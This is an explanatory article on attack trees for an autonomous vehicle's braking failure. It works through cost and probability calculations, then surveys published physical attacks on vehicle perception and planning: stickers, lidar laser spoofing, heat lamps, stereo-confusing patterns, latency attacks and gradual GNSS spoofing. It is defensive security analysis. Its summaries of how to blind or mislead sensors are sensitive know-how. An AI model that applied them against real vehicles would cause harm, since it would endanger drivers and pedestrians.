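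The proof turns a logic puzzle into an attack tree. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 3 is off", and the goal is to find a setting that meets all the conditions. In the tree, each switch has two leaves, one for "on" and one for "off". The root is an AND node, and below it is an OR node for each condition and another for each switch, which requires at least one of that switch's two leaves. With 50 switches, every successful attack needs at least 50 leaves. An attack with exactly 50 chooses one position for each switch and meets every condition, so it solves the puzzle. Anyone who could always find the smallest attack quickly could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

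This result is about the worst case, and many trees are much easier to calculate. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that an analyst can calculate part of a tree separately if that part connects to the rest only through its top node. In the second drawing of the braking tree, everything below "attack from inside" is such a part. Even if the leaves inside it overlapped in complicated ways, the analyst would need only its result to calculate the rest of the tree. The analyst can then use the slower method only for the parts with shared leaves.

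### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the leaves. Every path through it ends in success or failure. Each leaf comes up at most once on a path, and the questions always come in the same order.

In the office example, the first question could be whether the intruder has forged a badge. If so, the attack succeeds. If not, the next question is whether the intruder has distracted the guard. If not, the attack fails. If so, it succeeds only if the intruder also follows an employee through the door. Two paths lead to success, and no path counts the cost of the badge more than once. Forging a badge costs $100, while distracting the guard and following an employee costs $30 + $80 = $110, so the cheapest attack costs $100.

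The diagram for the braking tree has six questions, starting with L and ending with B, and the analyst works backwards from B. To find the cost at each question, the analyst adds the cost of the leaf to the "yes" route, adds nothing to the "no" route, and keeps the cheaper route to success. To find the chance of success, the analyst multiplies each route's chance by the probability of its answer and adds the two results.

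| Question | If yes | If no | Lowest cost from here | Chance from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B? | success | failure | 4 | 0.5 |
| P? | success | ask B | min(3, 4) = 3 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 |
| N? | ask P | failure | 20 + 3 = 23 | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
| H2? | success | ask N | min(10, 23) = 10 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.045 = 0.236 |
| H1? | ask H2 | ask N | min(2 + 10, 23) = 12 | 0.5 × 0.236 + 0.5 × 0.045 = 0.1405 |
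| L? | success | ask H1 | min(5, 12) = 5 | 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.1405 ≈ 0.209 |

The last row gives the cheapest attack and the correct total chance of success. Adding the chances is valid because an attack can follow only one path through the diagram. The method also saves work, since the analyst works out the value for the question about N only once, even though two different answers lead to it.

Fault tree analysts used these diagrams before Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues adapted the method to attack trees in general. The method works for any semiring measure in which an unnecessary step can never improve an attack. This includes cost but excludes the greatest damage, because extra steps may increase the damage. The time needed is proportional to the size of the diagram, which depends heavily on the order of the questions and, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of leaves.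 Finding the best order is NP-hard, but rules of thumb often give compact diagrams.

### Weighing cost against chance

In the calculations so far, {L} has the lowest cost and {H1, H2} has the highest chance of success. To compare attacks on both measures, analysts use a Pareto front, which is the set of attacks that no other attack dominates. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

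Among the four minimal attacks, {L} and {H1, H2} are on the front. Both network attacks cost more than {H1, H2} and are less likely to work, so an attacker who cares only about cost and chance has no reason to choose them. An attacker may also combine attacks, and then the front, leaving out the option of doing nothing, is:

| Steps the attacker tries | Cost | Chance that the vehicle does not brake in time |
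|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 0.08 |
| H1, H2 | 12 | 0.10 |
| L, H1, H2 | 17 | 0.172 |
| L, H1, H2, N, P | 40 | 0.205 |
| All six | 44 | 0.209 |

An attacker with $17,000 can reach a 0.172 chance of success, and spending another $27,000 raises it by less than 0.04. The table shows what attackers with different budgets could achieve. Listing only the best attack would leave this out.

It would also be a poor guide for the defender. The next table shows what happens if the manufacturer blocks one leaf completely.

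| Blocked leaf | Cheapest attack left | Highest chance for a single attack | Chance if the attacker tries everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.10 | 0.209 |
| L | 12 | 0.10 | 0.141 |
| H1 or H2 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.121 |
| N | 5 | 0.10 | 0.172 |

A manufacturer that looked only at the cheapest attack would block L. If it cared most about an attacker who tries everything, protecting one of the sensors would be better. Blocking N helps least with these values, although it looked attractive before the leaves had values. If N had a chance of 0.5 instead of 0.05, blocking it would help most against that attacker, cutting the total chance of success from about 0.54 to 0.17. The ranking of defences can therefore depend on a poorly known value.

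When leaf values are uncertain, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues suggest giving each leaf a range and calculating the result at both ends. If L costs between 3 and 20, the cheapest attack costs between 3 and 12, because the attacker would hide the car instead if L cost more than 12. They also show how to list several of the best attacks instead of one. In the braking tree, the cheapest attacks are {L} at 5, {H1, H2} at 12, {N, P} at 23 and {N, B} at 24.

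Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga studied the Pareto front for cost and damage. In their example, a cyberattack that stops a factory's production costs 1 and does $200,000 of damage. Breaking in and planting a bomb costs 5 and does $310,000 of damage, because it also destroys a production robot. Looking only for the cheapest way to stop production would miss the more destructive attack. Their model also counts damage from attacks that never reach the root. For example, forcing the factory door without planting a bomb costs 2 and does $10,000 of damage, although production continues.

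Such fronts can be hard to calculate even without shared leaves. Finding the most damaging attack within a budget resembles packing a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit, a classic hard problem. The front can also be enormous. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga construct a tree in which every combination of leaves is on the front, so ten leaves give 1,024 points. Most trees have smaller fronts. Their method discards dominated attacks at each node, while keeping those that might still do more damage higher up the tree, and this cut some calculations from several hours to less than a tenth of a second.

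In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) calculate a front that compares the defender's spending with the attacker's lowest cost. In one example, the attacker can choose between two attacks that cost 5 and 10, and the defences against them cost 4 and 8 respectively. If the defender spends nothing, the attacker pays 5. Spending 4 on the first defence forces the attacker to pay 10, and spending 12 on both stops every attack. Spending 8 on the second defence alone is a waste because the attacker can still use the attack that costs 5.

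Copae and colleagues tested their methods on randomly generated trees with up to 325 nodes, far more than the braking tree has. They assume that the attacker sees which defences are in place and then chooses the cheapest attack that still works. This assumption is cautious for a vehicle, because an attacker who does not know about a defence may waste money on an attack that the manufacturer has already blocked.

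## Which attacks on sensors have been shown to work?

Three leaves of the braking tree concern perception: hiding the broken-down car from the camera (H1), hiding it from the lidar (H2) and delaying perception's output (L). Researchers have demonstrated attacks of all three kinds, using posters, lamps, lasers and stickers. Between them, these tools cause four kinds of error in perception's output: a real object is missing, a false one appears, a real one has the wrong position or label, or a correct description arrives too late. A false object makes a vehicle brake without cause, so it belongs in a different tree.

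The analyst also needs to know what access each attack requires and how the researchers tested it. Success on recorded images is much weaker evidence than success against a moving car.

### Two results from 2019

In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used a few small stickers on a road to make a Tesla running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steer towards the oncoming lane. The researchers had studied the car's software beforehand, but the attack needed access only to the road. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes less conspicuous markings from later work, which look like dirt on the road and cause a lane-centring system to steer left. Both attacks would be leaves in an attack tree for making a vehicle leave its lane.

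In 2019, Cao and colleagues attacked the lidar perception in Baidu's Apollo driving software. They used laser pulses to add false points to the sensor's point cloud, and Apollo's model detected a nonexistent vehicle ahead in about 75% of attempts. In simulation, the false obstacle made a moving vehicle brake hard and kept a stationary one from setting off. The attacker needed a line of sight to the sensor and precise timing.

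Lidar spoofing has since become its own research field. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on perception, including eight in which false signals are injected into lidar by laser or electromagnetic interference. Of the 48 studies, 17 cover attacks on cameras, 17 on lidar, 7 on radar and 7 on sensor fusion.

### Hiding a real object

Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from YOLOv3, a widely used detection model, both indoors and outdoors. This is close to H1, but in the braking example the attacker would have to reach the broken-down car and put the patch on its rear, which faces the approaching vehicle's camera.

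An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges exposures of different lengths so that bright and dark areas both stay visible. This relies on steady lighting between the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed light that reached some exposures much more than others, and the merged image could come out darker than with no added light. The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera, but doesn't need access to it, knowledge of its software or exact synchronisation with it.

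Domeke and colleagues tested eight camera platforms. The share of extremely dark frames reached 50.0% on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a home security camera. For driving, they used a stationary comma 3X, which runs the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of frames, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by up to 90.8%. OpenPilot's display did not show the planned path or the blocked-path signal that appeared in the control trials. Domeke and colleagues do not attribute this to any particular part of the software.

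These results support H1 only in part. A dark image does not necessarily make the system miss a car, and in the OpenPilot test more than three quarters of the frames escaped severe darkening. The leaf should also state the conditions for the attack, because the effect in simulation was strongest in low ambient light, at short range and with the light aimed almost directly at the camera. The attack does not target newer cameras that capture the whole brightness range at once. One promising defence is software that discards the inconsistent exposure before merging the rest. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases without rejecting a clean one, although Domeke and colleagues tested it in their own image-processing software and not inside a commercial camera.

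Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, help some self-driving vehicles detect people at night and in fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked three such cameras with a $20 heat lamp. When a very hot object is in view, the camera may have to spread its limited range of grey levels over a much wider range of temperatures, so a person stands out less. The attacker can place the lamp by the roadside and does not need access to the vehicle. The attacker does need to know how the camera processes its images, but may be able to learn this from manuals and data sheets.

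The strongest test used cameras on a car moving at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian who stood next to the lamp. With one camera, all three detection models missed the pedestrian in every image. With the second, they missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of images, and with the third, in 43% to 78%. The third camera uses a proprietary method to adjust contrast, which may explain why the models missed the pedestrian less often.

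The braking example involves a car, and the attack works less well on cars than on pedestrians. In simulated tests on recorded images, with a contrast method called CLAHE, the models missed 66% to 81% of pedestrians but 31% to 46% of cars. Hiding a car from a thermal camera therefore needs a separate leaf in the attack tree, with its own number.

For H2, Khan and colleagues list several approaches, including placing objects on a vehicle's roof, blinding the lidar with strong laser light, and using electromagnetic interference. They found that attacks that work without knowledge of the perception model mostly target cameras, while lidar and radar attacks tend to assume such knowledge. This agrees with the order of the fictitious values in the braking tree, where hiding the car from the lidar costs more and succeeds less often than hiding it from the camera.

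Radar attacks are less common in the literature. Radio signals can make a radar detect false objects, miss real vehicles or measure their speed wrongly, and foil-wrapped objects can also mislead it. The example vehicle never brakes on radar alone, so this tree doesn't need a step for hiding the car from the radar. If the manufacturer let radar alone trigger the brakes, the attacker would have to defeat a third sensor.

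### Creating a false object

Attackers can create false objects with simple materials. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used a mirror sheet on the road to create something like a shadow in the lidar's point cloud, which a detection model mistook for a car. They report results at distances from 1 to 14 metres and a defence that stopped the attack in all their tests. For cameras, Gupta and Passerone describe posters that blend into the road surface but make models detect an object that isn't there, and researchers have tested these posters physically. An attacker could also use an electronic display showing a pedestrian or vehicle.

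The thermal cameras were vulnerable during recalibration, which they perform every few minutes to correct for sensor drift. If a hot object is in view at that time, the camera treats part of the object's heat as an error and subtracts it from subsequent images. After the object has gone, this leaves a mark of the same shape in the image until a later calibration removes it. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used a lamp shaped like a person to produce false pedestrians that appeared after the attack had ended.

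They then drove the cameras along a 500-metre stretch at 40 km/h. The success rate across the three detection models was at least 91.8% for one camera, 83.6% for another and 55.1% for the third. These rates don't reflect how hard the attack is to prepare. The lamp was half a metre from two of the cameras and three metres from the third, and the exposure took between several seconds and more than a minute, depending on the camera and the time of day. An attacker would probably need the vehicle to wait at traffic lights. In an attack tree, this is an ordered AND node, in which the attacker first exposes the camera while the vehicle is stationary and then lets the vehicle drive away with the false pedestrian in its images.

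In the same study, a reflection inside the lens of one camera created another kind of false pedestrian. In a stationary test at night, with the lamp 2 metres away, it fooled all three models every time. When the camera moved towards the lamp at only 2.5 km/h, its success rates fell to 76%, 28% and 24%. An analyst who used the stationary result for a moving vehicle would greatly overestimate the attack's success rate.

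### Moving or misreading a real object

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and works out distance from the shift between the two images. Close objects shift more than distant ones:

distance = focal length × spacing of the lenses / shift

Suppose a stereo camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.3 metres apart. An object that shifts by 5 pixels between the two images is 1,000 × 0.3 / 5 = 60 metres away. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images, which is difficult with repeating stripes because they look alike. If a wrong match reduces the shift to 4 pixels, the object appears to be 75 metres away. If it increases the shift to 6 pixels, the object appears to be 50 metres away. The same one-pixel mistake therefore causes a larger error when the object appears too far away (15 metres) than when it appears too close (10 metres).

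*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple repeating patterns can make stereo cameras misjudge distance. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a second commercial camera and a model that combines stereo with lidar were also vulnerable. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The attack also worked in simulation at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

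*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that when researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, part of that vehicle seemed closer than it was. The attacker needs to get the pattern onto an obstacle but does not need access to the camera, and a small pattern can be enough. Regular stripes on a fence can cause similar errors without any attacker, so a fault tree may also need a leaf for such patterns.

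In the braking example, the danger is that the broken-down car seems farther away than it is. If it appeared 20 metres too far away throughout the approach, the vehicle would start braking at an apparent distance of 25 metres, when only 5 metres remained. Braking at 8 metres per second squared over those 5 metres would reduce its speed from 20 to √(20² − 2 × 8 × 5) ≈ 17.9 metres per second, so it would hit the car at about 64 km/h. This example is illustrative and uses the largest shift the team reported. In their driving test, the obstacle instead seemed closer and the vehicle braked. Still, the result justifies adding a leaf under "the vehicle misjudges the distance" that does not require the attacker to enter the internal network.

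Earlier studies had suggested similar results. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how stereo software can mistake two separate light sources for one object and so detect a false obstacle nearby. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identifies repeated blocks as one of three key features of effective patches. In its physical test, a small ground vehicle with cameras at the height of a typical SUV's cameras approached the patches and stopped 2 metres away.

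Single-lens cameras are also vulnerable. They provide no second image for comparison, so a neural network estimates distance from cues such as perspective. *π-Jack* reports an attack on these cues that increased the mean distance error by more than 14 metres, although the attacker had no knowledge of the network. In simulation, the attack caused faulty lane changes, sudden braking and collisions.

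Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, summarises a "perspective-shift" attack in which someone with physical access to the vehicle puts a particular kind of tape over the lidar or camera. Researchers from Munich presented the attack at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference. Both sensors are accessible from outside, and Laskov doubts that owners often check them for tape. The summary supports a leaf such as "tape over a sensor while the vehicle is parked", but it gives no success rate for estimating the leaf's probability. An attacker could tape both sensors in one visit to the parked vehicle, even if each needs a separate piece.

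Some attacks make a vehicle misread an object rather than misplace it, and most of the examples involve traffic signs. In one case from Gupta and Passerone's survey, sunlight reflected from a round mirror caused a model to read a 30 km/h speed limit as 80. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) attack sign recognition with light just outside the visible range, using equipment that costs less than $50 and takes a few tens of seconds to set up. They also propose a detection method that scores up to 99% on F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms. Khan and colleagues point out that automotive cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so such attacks may need a much stronger source to work against a real vehicle.

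The example vehicle could overlook the broken-down car if its perception system mislabelled the car and its planning system treated that label as something safe to drive over. Misreading a sign could not cause this.

### Delaying the output

Leaf L requires perception to be more than 1.75 seconds late. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer delay in simulation. The attack targeted Pix2seq, a detection model that lists objects one item at a time until it produces an end symbol. The attack makes this symbol less likely, so the model keeps adding to the list. Average processing time rose from about 0.1 to about 3.2 seconds.

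A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second covers 64 metres in 3.2 seconds, so it would hit the broken-down car before perception had reported it if the camera first recorded the car at 60 metres. When Chen and colleagues tested a car-following scenario, all 40 runs with the attack ended in a collision, and there were no collisions without it. The controller tried to predict where other vehicles had moved during the delay, but such predictions usually reach only about 2 seconds ahead. In another scenario, the vehicle ran a red light.

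The attacker would place a sticker at the roadside or on the camera. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the perception model completely, perhaps after buying or renting the same kind of vehicle and analysing its software. The simulated vehicle also detected other vehicles by camera alone. Pix2seq is particularly vulnerable because the length of its output varies. For other detectors, the amount of work varies less from image to image, although Khan and colleagues describe attacks that slow object tracking by flooding it with false boxes. Chen and colleagues also cite SlowLiDAR, an attack that increased the processing time of lidar detection by more than 3,000%.

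A simple check might help against L. Perception normally produces output about ten times a second, so the vehicle could start to slow down if nothing new arrived for half a second. In the braking example, it would have travelled only 10 metres by then. An attacker could trigger this check to slow the vehicle without cause, but that is usually less dangerous than driving on with old data.

### When is fusion an AND node?

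The braking tree has an AND node above H1 and H2 because the example vehicle brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects the car. A different manufacturer might require both sensors to agree before braking, to avoid false alarms. The attacker would then need to fool only one of them, so the node would become an OR node. With the earlier values of 0.5 for H1 and 0.2 for H2, an attacker who tries both would have a 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 chance of hiding the car, up from 0.10.

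False objects have the opposite pattern:

| When the vehicle brakes | To hide a real car | To create a false car |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects a car | Fool both sensors (AND) | Fool one sensor (OR) |
| Both sensors detect a car | Fool one sensor (OR) | Fool both sensors (AND) |

With two sensors, a manufacturer cannot get an AND node for both attacks by changing the braking rule, because making a real car harder to hide makes a false car easier to create. A third sensor allows a compromise. If the vehicle brakes when at least two of the three sensors detect an object, the attacker has to fool two sensors either to hide a car or to create a false one. In the attack tree, each of these goals is an OR node above three AND nodes, one for each pair of sensors.

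Leaf L has the same problem. The braking tree treats delay as a single step, which is right if fusion waits for the slower sensor. If the vehicle can act on whichever result arrives first, the attacker has to delay both the camera and lidar results, so L becomes an AND node with two leaves.

These rules apply to what Khan and colleagues call late fusion, in which each sensor has its own detection software and the vehicle merges their lists of detected objects. In early fusion, the vehicle combines the sensors' data before it detects anything, and a trained model sets how much weight each sensor gets. The node above such a model may be neither AND nor OR. For example, a strong attack on one sensor might work alone, while a weak one might work only when combined with a small change to the other sensor.

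In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two models that combine thermal and ordinary camera images, altering only the thermal images. The false pedestrians from lens reflections still fooled the models in up to 98.0% and 91.1% of cases, and the marks left by calibration in up to 69.7% and 56.4%. When the heat lamp made pedestrians harder to detect, the accuracy score for pedestrians, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.80 in one model and by 0.31 in the other.

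The practical approach is to treat "fool the fusion model by altering its thermal input" as one leaf and take its value from tests of that particular model. An AND node would wrongly require a successful attack on the ordinary camera as well, and an OR node would not account for how the ordinary images reduced the success of some attacks.

### One object against both sensors

Even when the vehicle brakes if either sensor detects an obstacle, one attack may achieve both H1 and H2. Gupta and Passerone's survey includes work from 2021 by Cao and colleagues, who used 3D-printed objects to attack camera and lidar together. An object's shape affects both the image and the laser returns, so a single shape can mislead both sensors. Cao and colleagues reported a success rate above 90%, and in their simulation the vehicle hit the object in every run. The attacker only has to place the object on the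 road, but designing it requires detailed knowledge of the perception software.

This attack needs a leaf of its own:

- The obstacle goes undetected (OR)
  - Hide it from each sensor separately (AND)
    - H1: hide it from the camera
    - H2: hide it from the lidar
  - O: place one object that evades both sensors

The node now refers to an "obstacle" instead of the broken-down car, because the vehicle fails to detect the printed object itself, not a car behind it. The root needs the same change. The tree then has a fifth minimal attack, {O}, which a defence that blocks H1 may not block.

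The two original leaves can also be related without being identical. If the chance that both leaves succeed is 0.20 instead of 0.10, the chance that an attacker who tries everything succeeds rises from 0.209 to 1 − 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.955 ≈ 0.297. To measure how often both leaves succeed, the analyst needs tests that record both sensors during the same attack.

Adding radar may not restore independence. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which physical objects interfered with lidar, camera and radar at the same time. Sensors may also share a weakness inside the vehicle. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Pajic and colleagues, 2023) considers malicious code that alters sensor data before perception receives it. If one supplier provides both sensors, an attacker who compromises that supplier might achieve both H1 and H2.

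### False lidar points that agree with the camera

A vehicle that fuses lidar and camera data could reject early lidar spoofing when the false points suggested a car where the camera showed an empty road. Researchers at Duke University found a way round this in 2022. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, because objects of different sizes at different distances along the same line of sight can produce much the same box in the image. The attacker can therefore add lidar points in front of or behind a real car, within the region that the camera's box covers, without contradicting the image. The frustum attack is named after the shape of this region.

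Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked against six types of perception system, three using lidar alone and three combining lidar with a camera, and evaded three specialised defences. The attacker must aim a laser at the lidar but does not need to know the perception model. Miroslav Pajic, who worked on the study, told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International that "just a few datapoints" could confuse these systems and lead them to make dangerous decisions.

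An attacker may therefore be able to defeat two sensors by attacking one, because the camera's correct image makes the false lidar points more credible. The leaf "spoof the lidar" does require a real object in the right direction, which in the braking example is the broken-down car. The attacker could try to make that car appear farther away, so the attack belongs under "the vehicle misjudges the distance".

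Khan and colleagues simulated false data for both sensors by inserting an image of a pedestrian into a recorded camera scene and matching points into the lidar data. The detection model identified a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. In a real attack, the two signals would have to match in position and arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other.

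This result is weak evidence for a leaf of an attack tree. Khan and colleagues present only one scene, give no success rate, and used edited data instead of lasers. They call the detection model a fusion version of PointPillars, which normally processes only lidar points, but they don't explain how the image entered the model. The test therefore may not show that the false image made any difference.

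There is also little research on attacks against fusion. Only four of the seven fusion studies in the review attack several sensors in a coordinated way, while the other three disrupt fusion through a single sensor. Khan and colleagues found that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence against a new attack without testing whether it works. An analyst who assumes an AND node because the vehicle uses fusion is also relying on an untested defence.

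### From a fooled model to a vehicle that does not brake

Most of the success rates above are based on a detection model's output, usually for individual images. The chance that an attack prevents the vehicle from braking can be much lower.

Suppose the perception system analyses ten images a second, which gives it about 17 images as the vehicle moves from 60 to 25 metres from the broken-down car. If an attack makes the model miss the car in 93% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all 17 is 0.93¹⁷ ≈ 0.29. An analyst who entered 0.93 for the leaf would overstate the attack's chance of success by a factor of about three.

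When tracking objects, many systems ignore one that appears in only a single image, in case it is an error. If a single detection is not enough to make the vehicle brake, the attack can fail once and still succeed overall, and its chance of success over a whole approach rises to about 0.66. This figure assumes that the detector's misses are independent, which is unlikely. The same angle or lighting may cause several in a row, which could help or hinder the attacker. Repeating the whole approach is therefore the best way to measure the chance of success.

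False braking is easier to cause than missed braking. In the stereo camera test, half a second of false distance data was enough to trigger emergency braking, whereas an attacker who wants to prevent braking in the example must sustain the error for more than 1.75 seconds. Analysts should therefore not apply a high success rate for false obstacles to the leaves for hidden ones.

The next table shows how far the researchers followed the effects of seven attacks:

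| Attack | Furthest effect shown | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on the road (2019) | Car steers towards the oncoming lane | Real car |
| Repeating patterns against stereo cameras | Emergency braking | Real-world driving test |
| Misleading perspective cues for a single camera | Sudden braking and collisions | Simulation |
| One object against camera and lidar | Collisions | Simulation |
| Delayed perception | Collisions and red-light running | Simulation |
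| Pulsed light against HDR cameras | Path missing from the display | Stationary device outdoors |
| Heat against thermal cameras | Missed and false pedestrians | Cameras on a car at 40 km/h |

Five of the seven attacks in the table changed how a vehicle drove, but only two did so outside simulation, and neither of those made a vehicle fail to brake. The table is not a random sample of the research, and nobody seems to have recently counted how many studies changed how a real vehicle drove. The closest count is by Khan and colleagues, who found that 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed (31%) included real-world tests, and fewer still covered varied weather and lighting. The share that showed an effect on a whole vehicle could be lower than 31%, since a physical test may involve only a camera and a printed sign.

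The gap exists partly because tests with real vehicles need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive equipment. Simulators are cheaper, but Khan and colleagues note that the common ones lack built-in support for realistic physical attacks, such as a laser that weakens in fog or overloads a sensor. A simulation can therefore show how a vehicle would respond to an error without showing that an attacker could cause that error on a real road.

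An analyst can separate evidence about single images from evidence about sustained attacks by splitting a leaf of the attack tree. "Hide the car from the camera" becomes an AND node with two steps: "make the model miss the car in a single image" and "keep this up from 60 to 25 metres". Many published experiments provide evidence for the first step. For the second, the analyst will often have to rely on simulation or commission a test with the actual vehicle.

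## How can an attack reach planning and control?

Planning and control act on what other parts of the vehicle send them, so an attacker can make a vehicle drive dangerously without changing either. The attacker can corrupt the description of the road, falsify the vehicle's position or replace commands on its internal network. Another driver can also provoke a dangerous response just by the way they drive. As a tree:

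- The vehicle follows an unsafe path or speed (OR)
  - Planning acts on a wrong description of the road (AND)
    - Cause an error in perception's output
    - Make the error large enough, at the right moment, to change the plan
  - Planning acts on a false position (OR)
    - Forge satellite signals
    - Alter position messages inside the vehicle (AND)
      - N: enter the internal network
      - Change or delay the messages
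  - The vehicle carries out altered commands (AND)
    - N: enter the internal network
    - Replace or suppress the commands
  - Another vehicle's driving provokes an unsafe response

In the braking tree, an attacker had to enter the internal network (N) before shifting the reported position. An attacker can also shift it from outside by forging satellite signals, so keeping attackers out of the network is no longer enough to protect the position data.

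### A small perception error at the wrong moment

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) shows why "perception is wrong" is a poor leaf for the perception branch. The researchers looked for errors that would make a planner cause a collision even though perception's output scored well on standard quality measures. They tested two planners in five simulated situations, such as overtaking a stationary vehicle and turning across oncoming traffic. They had first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical perception errors in each situation caused no collisions.

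The search started by deleting one vehicle from the perceived scene for the whole run. If this caused a collision, the search shortened the deletion until it was just long enough to cause one. It then restored some of the missing detections, with small errors in position and orientation, and kept changes that raised the quality score but still led to a collision.

In the left-turn scenario, one missed detection and an average error of 6 centimetres across 389 successful detections were enough to make the output harmful. This output scored 0.98 out of 1 on the nuScenes detection score, which combines how reliably a model detects objects with how accurately it places them. Most of the harmful outputs scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on recorded drives.

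Sadeghi and colleagues wrote the errors directly into perception's output, so they showed which errors would cause a failure but not that an attacker could produce those errors. When they added random changes to the errors, the share of runs that ended in failure fell quickly, so an attacker with a poster or a laser may not be precise enough to succeed.

An analyst who defines the leaf "perception is wrong" as a low quality score would therefore miss some errors that cause crashes and include many that don't affect driving. A better leaf specifies the object, the error and the moment, as in "perception misplaces the oncoming car while the vehicle is turning".

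The way testers choose their tests also affects the leaf's value. Random sampling found no collisions in a system that a directed search could defeat. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, argue that testers should judge a defence by how hard it is for an attacker to defeat. They compared two defences against altered stop signs. One cross-checked two detection models and a map, and the other never raised an alarm. The two scored similarly on some altered signs, so a fixed test set of those signs could not have distinguished them. A search of 150 attempts, each taking about an hour, found no sign that defeated the cross-checking defence. This measure of effort is more useful for an attack tree than a pass rate.

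Later stages can also enlarge an error. Zhang and colleagues note that creating a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar, where it would trigger hard braking, is difficult. A false vehicle farther away may be enough to cause braking if it appears to move. Tracking follows it, prediction extends its movement into the autonomous vehicle's path, and planning brakes to avoid the predicted collision. The attacker has to keep the false vehicle consistent over many frames, so this attack path needs its own conditions in a tree for unnecessary braking.

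### False positions from satellite signals

Besides a transmitter, an attacker forging satellite signals often needs to know the vehicle's current location, route and destination, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026). GNSS is the general term for satellite positioning systems such as GPS. In the diagrams of Zhang and colleagues, the false signal must also dominate the vehicle's other position data. "Forge satellite signals" is therefore an AND node rather than a single step.

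*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes GPS spoofing attacks that steer a vehicle off its route turn by turn, make a stationary vehicle appear to move, or make a moving one appear stationary, which may cause an abrupt stop at a junction. Small shifts in the spoofed position, all in the same direction, are much harder to detect than a single jump.

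An attacker can make a false position shift look plausible by spreading it over many readings. Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 metres per second and receives ten position readings a second, so it moves 2 metres between readings. If the attacker shifts the reported position forward by 1 metre in one step, the vehicle seems to have travelled at 30 metres per second. If the attacker spreads the same shift over 10 seconds, each reading adds only 1 centimetre to the error and the apparent speed is 20.1 metres per second.

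Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, detect gradual spoofing by tracking how the difference between the movement implied by satellite readings and the movement measured on board develops. On one dataset, their method detected both attacks within four readings of their start. However, *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* warns that a sophisticated attacker can evade filters by keeping the false track consistent with the vehicle's real movements and the road network. It proposes also checking whether the manoeuvre implied by the satellite data matches what the cameras show.

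Satellite spoofing can affect perception too. A lidar scan takes time, so software corrects the point cloud for the vehicle's motion during the scan. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes an attack in which false satellite data distorts this correction and causes detection errors. The leaf for forged satellite signals may therefore belong under both localisation and perception.

### Misleading a planner during an overtaking manoeuvre

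In 2023, Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, in *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, measured what false position data does to a planner. Their target was OpenPlanner 2.5, which a shuttle programme uses on real roads in Europe. It follows written rules instead of a learned model. It generates several parallel tracks, calculates a cost for each and chooses the cheapest. The cost is a weighted sum of five parts:

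- distance from the central track
- switching from one track to another
- risk of a collision ahead or behind
- risk of a collision to the side
- poor visibility

Suppose, as an invented example, that the planner assigns a cost of 0.50 to staying in the passing lane and 0.60 to moving back in front of the slower car. If a false position makes the gap to that car look wider, the sideways collision cost might fall by 0.15. This lowers the cost of moving back to 0.45, so the planner, correctly following its rules, makes the vehicle cut in too early.

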